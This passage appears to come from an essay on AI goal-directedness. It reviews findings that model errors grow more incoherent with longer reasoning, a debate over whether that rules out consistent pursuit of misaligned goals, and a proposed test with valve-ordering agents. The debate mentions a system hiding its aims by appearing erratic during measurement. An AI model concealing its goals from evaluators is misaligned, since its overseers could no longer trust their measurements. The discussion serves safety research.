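| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 11 and 13, equally often | 12 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 12, equally often | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
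| 9.9 and 10.1, equally often | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The experiments used versions of this formula for multiple-choice questions and for programming tasks, where the researchers recorded which checks the model's code passed.

Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, in every task and model they measured. They consider this their most robust finding. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Averaging several answers gives a less variable result, but an agent often cannot undo its actions and try again.

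In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably.

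Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that the incoherence ratio ignores how large the error is. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of almost 1 but is hardly ever wrong (the last row of the table shows the same pattern). Such a system could pursue a harmful goal very effectively. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

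A commenter added that good strategies are sometimes random. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent.

A defender of the paper in the same discussion argues that a very capable system with a wrong goal would usually see which action serves that goal best, and so would fail in the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are then some evidence that a system is not of this kind. The critic answers that a system hiding its aims could look harmless and erratic during the measurements. That is possible, but the results would then be uninformative about such systems rather than evidence that they exist.

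One of the researchers accepted in the discussion that "coherence" was a confusing word and that some of the conclusions for AI safety were overstated. The paper's current version uses "error-incoherence", but still predicts that inconsistent failures will be more likely than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. The finding about length is solid for tasks with a known right answer. But the researchers say the training objectives in their tasks were not seriously wrong. When the objective is wrong, which is the case the catastrophe argument is about, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable.

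The results do not support a comparison with habitual rats either. A rat that presses for poisoned pellets repeats the same mistake, whereas models whose long attempts go wrong in a different way each time are more like a person who loses track of what they are doing.

### A test that could separate the positions

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that Everitt's score might avoid some of the problems because it compares an agent with its own abilities. Goal-directedness is harder to measure when several agents interact. If one mouse in a maze sees a second mouse turn away from the cheese, the second mouse may have lost the scent or may be bluffing. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. AI agents that work with people and with one another would raise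 the same difficulty.

The maze experiments support part of the objection. Moves by GPT-OSS-20B that are mistakes on the real map are often sensible on the reconstructed one, so its score depends on what the researcher assumes it believes. Any single score for how goal-directed a system is will depend on such assumptions.

But researchers do not need such a number to address the dispute about AI. Adams and Dickinson needed only a situation in which two explanations predicted different behaviour. Researchers could create one for AI agents by combining Schulz and Scheuber's design with a test of persistence.

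Suppose a company uses rewards to train two copies of an agent to order valves and filters for a factory, and trains one copy for much longer than the other. Each copy then finds, among its ordinary papers, a document mentioning that the factory has stopped making the only product that needs valves. Nobody tells either copy to stop ordering them. As in the 1981 experiment, other copies read a similar document about the filters instead. In a separate test, the valves are still useful but the usual supplier closes.

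| | Finds another supplier | Gives up when the supplier closes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stops ordering useless valves** | Works out consequences and pursues the outcome flexibly | Notices when an outcome loses its value but depends on a familiar method |
| **Keeps ordering useless valves** | Persists skilfully with a pointless aim | Follows learned rules |

The heuristic-policy claim predicts the bottom right cell, especially after long training and in situations unlike those in training. Writers who expect goal pursuit predict the top left, however long the training. An agent in the bottom left would fit neither prediction, since it would look habitual to a psychologist but still be hard to stop.

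The training must not include discontinued products, or the agent could pass by using a stored rule. The researchers would also need copies of the agent that only read about the training, and many repeated runs, so that they don't mistake scattered errors for habit. Even then, the test would cover only outcomes that someone had thought of making worthless, so it could show whether an agent still wants valves but not whether it wants something nobody thought to test.
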